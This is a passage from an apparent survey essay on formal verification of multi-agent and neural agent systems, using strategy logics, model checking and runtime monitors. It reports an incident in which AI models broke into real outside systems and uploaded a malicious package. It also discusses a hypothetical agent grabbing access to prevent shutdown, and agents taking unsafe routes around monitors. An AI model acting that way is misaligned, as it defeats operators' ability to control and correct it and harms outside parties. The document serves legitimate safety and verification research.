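If δ is 1, these conditions force y = x, and if δ is 0, they force y = 0. A network with 300 ReLU units needs up to 300 variables like δ.

Strategies need a few more variables. Suppose an agent can work or grab while an operator can wait or stop. To express ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩Xφ at a state x, the program contains these conditions:

- δ_work + δ_grab = 1, where both variables must be 0 or 1.
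- If δ_work = 1, then y_wait is the state that follows *work* with *wait*, and y_stop is the state that follows *work* with *stop*.
- If δ_grab = 1, the same holds with *grab* in place of *work*.
- φ is true at y_wait and at y_stop.

The solver chooses the agent's move by setting one of the two variables to 1. To cover whatever the operator does, the program includes a copy of the next state for each possible reply and requires φ to hold in all of them. For ⟦agent⟧Xφ, the program instead has one copy for each of the agent's moves, and the solver picks a reply to each. To look further ahead, the program repeats the construction from every copy.

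The formula has to hold at every initial state, and there may be infinitely many, so the tool searches for a counterexample. It negates the formula, which turns ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ into ⟦A⟧, and uses the solver to look for an initial state where the negation holds. If there is none, the original formula holds at every initial state. The tool can encode the whole search as one program, or create a separate program for each combination of choices and solve these in parallel.

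Each further step multiplies the number of copies, so the program can grow exponentially with k. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard and belongs to coNEXPTIME. Membership in coNEXPTIME means that whenever a formula is false, a computer can confirm this in exponential time if given the right evidence, which here is a set of values for the 0-or-1 variables. Their paper leaves open whether the problem is easier than coNEXPTIME. The same bounds hold for a bounded version of CTL on similar systems, so adding opponents doesn't worsen the known worst-case bounds.

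### Two aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues tested the tool, VENMAS, on VerticalCAS, a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. They gave each of two aircraft its own copy of the system. Each copy has nine neural networks, one for each advisory the aircraft might have received a second earlier. Each network has four inputs (the relative altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation) and seven hidden layers of 45 units. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores the nine possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The pilot then picks an acceleration that fits the advisory, from at most two options.

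At the start, the first aircraft is descending at 5 feet per second, the second is climbing at the same rate, and they are 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe means that the first pilot can make sure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. The table gives the time in seconds to check it with a single program, for four starting positions of the first aircraft, each give or take two feet:

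| k | 30 feet above | 10 feet below | 50 feet below | 90 feet below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.63 | 9.22 |

Splitting the problem into separate programs cut the time from 303 seconds to 59, but no version checked more than three steps from the first two positions. At k = 5, the single program contains 32 copies of the final state alone, and computing each copy involves two networks with 315 hidden units apiece.

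The experiment demonstrates a method, but a true answer doesn't mean that VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft apart. Even the five-second check ends 20 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, and the formula concerns only the last of those five seconds. The solver also uses rounded numbers and tolerates violations of up to one part in a million, so its answers are slightly weaker than exact proofs.

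### What the pilot "can" do

In a neural interpreted system, a strategy gives a set of permitted moves for each private state and percept, and the agent may pick a different move from the set each time. Such strategies need not be uniform. If a strategy permits every allowed move, the agent can wait until each step to choose, and its choice can depend on the whole state of the game. The encoding can therefore treat ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏφ as k separate one-step choices.

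This check ignores the limits on what players see, so it counts a player as able to do something even if the player doesn't know which action will work. The robber who doesn't know the vault's code would count as able to open it. The pilot's private state and percept contain only a climb rate and an advisory, but if the safe acceleration depends on the other aircraft's altitude, the check still lets the pilot choose correctly. A true answer therefore means that suitable accelerations exist, though the pilot may be unable to tell which ones they are. A false answer is more reliable, as with any check that ignores these limits.

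This also affects which of the network's mistakes the check can catch. The check accounts for a wrong advisory that leaves the pilot with only dangerous accelerations, but not for one that misleads the pilot in choosing among the accelerations that remain.

An operator who relies on a neural network to flag dangerous behaviour by an AI agent would have the same problem as the operator who reviews program changes. The check would count the operator as able to stop every dangerous action and no others, even if the network never flagged anything.

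### Any number of agents

VENMAS works only when the number of agents is known. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes this restriction for systems whose agents are all copies of one template. In these systems, each agent can observe which moves were made in the last round, but not who made each move or how many agents did.

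One method replaces all but a few of the agents with a single abstract agent. Its state records which template states are occupied by at least one agent, but not how many agents are in each. For a formula about what holds on every run for m agents, two checks are enough, one with m ordinary agents alone and one with m ordinary agents plus the abstract agent. If both succeed, the formula holds for any number of agents from m upwards.

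The example is a colony that needs a guard. Each agent starts with three points of health and can have at most four. Guarding takes away two points, resting restores one, and every agent loses three if nobody guards. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network that decides whether an agent volunteers. The check showed that two agents can both survive two rounds but not three. Each can guard once, which leaves both with two points, and guarding again would kill whoever did it. With three or more agents, at least two can survive five rounds, the most the researchers checked.

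"Can survive" here means only that they survive on at least one run. The specification language is a bounded version of CTL, so it cannot express whether two agents can ensure their own survival if the others refuse to guard. The stronger requirement, survival on every run, fails after one round because all the volunteers may rest. An ATL formula could express requirements between these two, but Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties to future work.

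### Agents with memory

The networks in VENMAS have no memory of their own. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. Each agent follows its trained network, and only the environment can vary, such as the wind in a landing task. The checker tests whether an LTL formula holds on every possible run. It therefore checks the agents' policies and does not quantify over strategies.

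Unlike the earlier work, it can handle goals without a time limit. The general problem is undecidable, so the tool sometimes has to answer "unknown". It uses three methods:

- It follows all runs for a fixed number of steps, which can expose a violation of Gφ or confirm that every run reaches φ.
- It looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached φ. The system could repeat this loop for ever, so Fφ is false.
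- It looks for a set of states that contains every initial state, that no transition leaves, and in which φ always holds. Such a set proves Gφ.

Each method must calculate which states the system can reach. Tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each number is fast, but these ranges can become too wide. In a small example from the paper, the ranges allow a network's output to reach 3 after three steps, although the true output is always 0. The tool therefore tries ranges first and uses mixed-integer programming if the result is inconclusive. It also uses the ranges to fix some of the 0-or-1 variables in advance.

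In one experiment, the tool proved that a trained network keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. In another, checks on the angle of a lunar lander after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. A 2019 method took more than two hours for five steps.

These results hold only for approximate physics, because Hosseini and colleagues replace the curved functions that describe how the pole and the lander move with piecewise-linear approximations. The network in the landing experiment is also small, with two recurrent layers of 32 units, while large language models have billions of parameters.

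### A language model as a player

To apply any of this to a language-model agent, we first have to decide what the states of the game are. Three choices lead to very different questions:

| What a state records | What happens at each step | What a checker can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The text so far | The model adds a word, with a probability for each | How likely is a bad output? |
| The situation in a task | The model's policy picks a move, and chance may affect the result | How likely is this policy to fail? |
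| Files, permissions and running programs | The agent and the other players each choose any available move | What can each side enforce? |

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) belongs to the first row. It describes a language model's outputs as a Markov chain, in which every step is random, and checks them with PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of length ten, so a checker has to keep to short outputs or leave out unlikely words.

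The approach in the second row comes from *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper's tool describes each state of a task to the language model in words, reads a move from the answer and builds only the part of the game that these moves can reach. An existing probabilistic model checker then evaluates the result. The language model sees only the current state, so the method doesn't cover an agent that acts on a long conversation or its own notes.

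ATL needs the third kind of model. The moves would be tool calls, grouped by effect: reading a file, sending a message, starting a program, changing a permission. The other players would be the operator, the users, any other agents, and whoever writes the web pages and emails that the agent reads. The language model would be a player that could choose any available move at any time. The check wouldn't depend on the model's parameters, so a result about what the agent cannot do would still hold after further training, provided that the agent got no new moves.

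No published study up to December 2026 seems to have used ATL or strategy logic to verify language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. Only two verify systems with several agents, and neither uses ATL, ATL* or any concept from game theory. One checks LTL formulas on a single automaton that represents several robots. The other, AgentVerify, places the language model inside a finite-state machine, assumes it can give any answer, and checks CTL formulas.

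AgentVerify's approach is already close to a game because it covers every answer the language model could give. But CTL cannot distinguish the model's choices from anyone else's. A modeller who recorded which player makes each choice could check ATL formulas on the same machine.

Dantas and colleagues object that ordinary ATL assumes perfect information, while language-model agents typically cannot see each other's internal state. Their objection weakens claims about what an operator or a team of agents can achieve, but not claims that an agent cannot force a breach.

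Other work from 2026 combines language models and strategic reasoning for different purposes. Aruta and colleagues use a language model to propose strategies for predefined games. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) is about turning ordinary sentences into formulas. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) comes closest to analysing the agents themselves. It analyses which properties hold when agents pursue LTL goals within a business process and each follows either a strategy that enforces its goal or a best-effort strategy. The framework is theoretical, and checking a property is 2EXPTIME-complete in the descriptions of the process and the goals.

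### Who writes the game model

The rules of a board game already define the model to be checked, but for an agent with access to a computer, somebody has to decide which tool calls to include and what each of them can do. A single move such as "run a command" may cover thousands of different effects.

Language models can write such descriptions, but errors may be hard to spot. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for describing the states and moves of a planning problem. Of the translations, 96.1% followed the grammar of PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. These figures come from one benchmark, and newer models may do much better, but the gap matters because a model checker will accept any description that follows the grammar, even if its meaning is wrong. Researchers are now studying such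 machine-written models directly, as in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026).

A safer use of a language model is to look for omissions in a human-written game model. If it suggests a move that the designers missed, they can try the move on the real system. This may expose a gap, and they lose only a little time if the suggestion is bad. Even if the language model finds nothing, the list of moves may still be incomplete.

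### A move that nobody modelled

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes an example of an omission. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

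Suppose the testers had written a game model beforehand, with a proposition *outside* meaning that the agent has affected a real system. They believed the test environment was closed, so no move in their model would have led to a state where *outside* is true. A model checker would have correctly found that ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬outside holds in that model. A faster algorithm or more expressive logic would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in how the model described the test environment.

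The testers could have guarded against this by treating the configuration as uncertain. In such a model, nature decides at the start whether the network is closed. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬outside is then false, but this formula is true:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(closed → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬outside)

If the network is closed, nothing outside it is ever affected. This result is less reassuring than the original but more useful, because it states the condition that someone must test on the real system before the agent starts.

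*I Would If I Could* offers a more systematic method. Formulas in its logic can grant moves to a player, and its models also list the effects of moves that the player doesn't currently have. A designer could search for a small set of extra moves that would let the agent force a breach. If one move is enough, the safety argument depends on the safeguard that blocks it. Checking the effect of a given set takes polynomial time, while deciding whether any set up to a certain size would be enough is NP-complete. The method covers moves that the designer believes are blocked, but only if the model describes their effects.

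An extra move for the agent can never reduce what the agent can force or increase what the operator can force. If the model gives the agent moves that it doesn't have, the checker may therefore raise false alarms, but a finding that the agent cannot force a breach remains valid. If the model gives the operator moves that the operator doesn't have, the checker may miss a breach that the agent can force. A cautious modeller therefore gives the agent every move that might exist and the operator only those that someone has tested.

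### Checking messages at run time

A monitor avoids part of this problem by checking what the agent does. It compares each message or tool call with a set of rules and can block those that break them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to recorded tool calls from two benchmarks for agent security. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses checks of recorded runs to measure whether agents follow procedures, to enforce those procedures and to train agents to follow them.

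*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) checks the messages that two agents exchange during a negotiation. The paper mentions ATL* as the main specification language for systems of several agents, but uses a much lighter check for speed. A program between the two negotiators inspects each message before passing it on. It returns messages that break a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline, to the sender. It flags messages that suggest confusion, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, but still passes them on.

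In their main experiment, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A twice as highly as B, and the other has the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total value of 400, while splitting everything equally gives 300. Two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each played 30 negotiations under three conditions:

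| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: share of best value | Standard deviation | Llama 4 Scout: share of best value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 0.753 | 0.102 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Fixed message format | 0.758 | 0.152 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Fixed format with checks | 0.782 | 0.083 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

These figures include only negotiations that ended in a deal, but all of them did once the messages had a fixed format. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the checks made results more consistent for both models. The evidence is good for the smaller model, but with 30 negotiations per condition, the larger model's drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance. The checks had little effect on the average value of the deals.

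A second experiment shows that an agent can have a good strategy and not follow it. Three agents made sealed bids for an item that was worth 90 to one of them and less to the others. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so no agent could gain by bidding anything other than what the item was worth to it. The agent that valued the item at 90 always won. It bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B.

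The checks cover only what the rules mention. Albayaydh and Zhao note that an agent could manipulate its counterpart through the wording of messages that break no rule. Agents may also find a way around a block. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they took other unsafe routes, such as making up identifiers. The survey rates the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from a single study.

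A monitor also observes only one run, so it cannot detect by itself what an agent has become able to do. In the shutdown game, a monitor checking a rule against turning the system off too late would report no violation when the agent grabs access, because nobody has tried to turn the system off yet. If the designers have a game model, they can compute the states where ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true and give the list to the monitor. The monitor would then block *grab* at s0, since that move can lead to s2, which is not on the list. It would still miss any route to s2 that the model leaves out.
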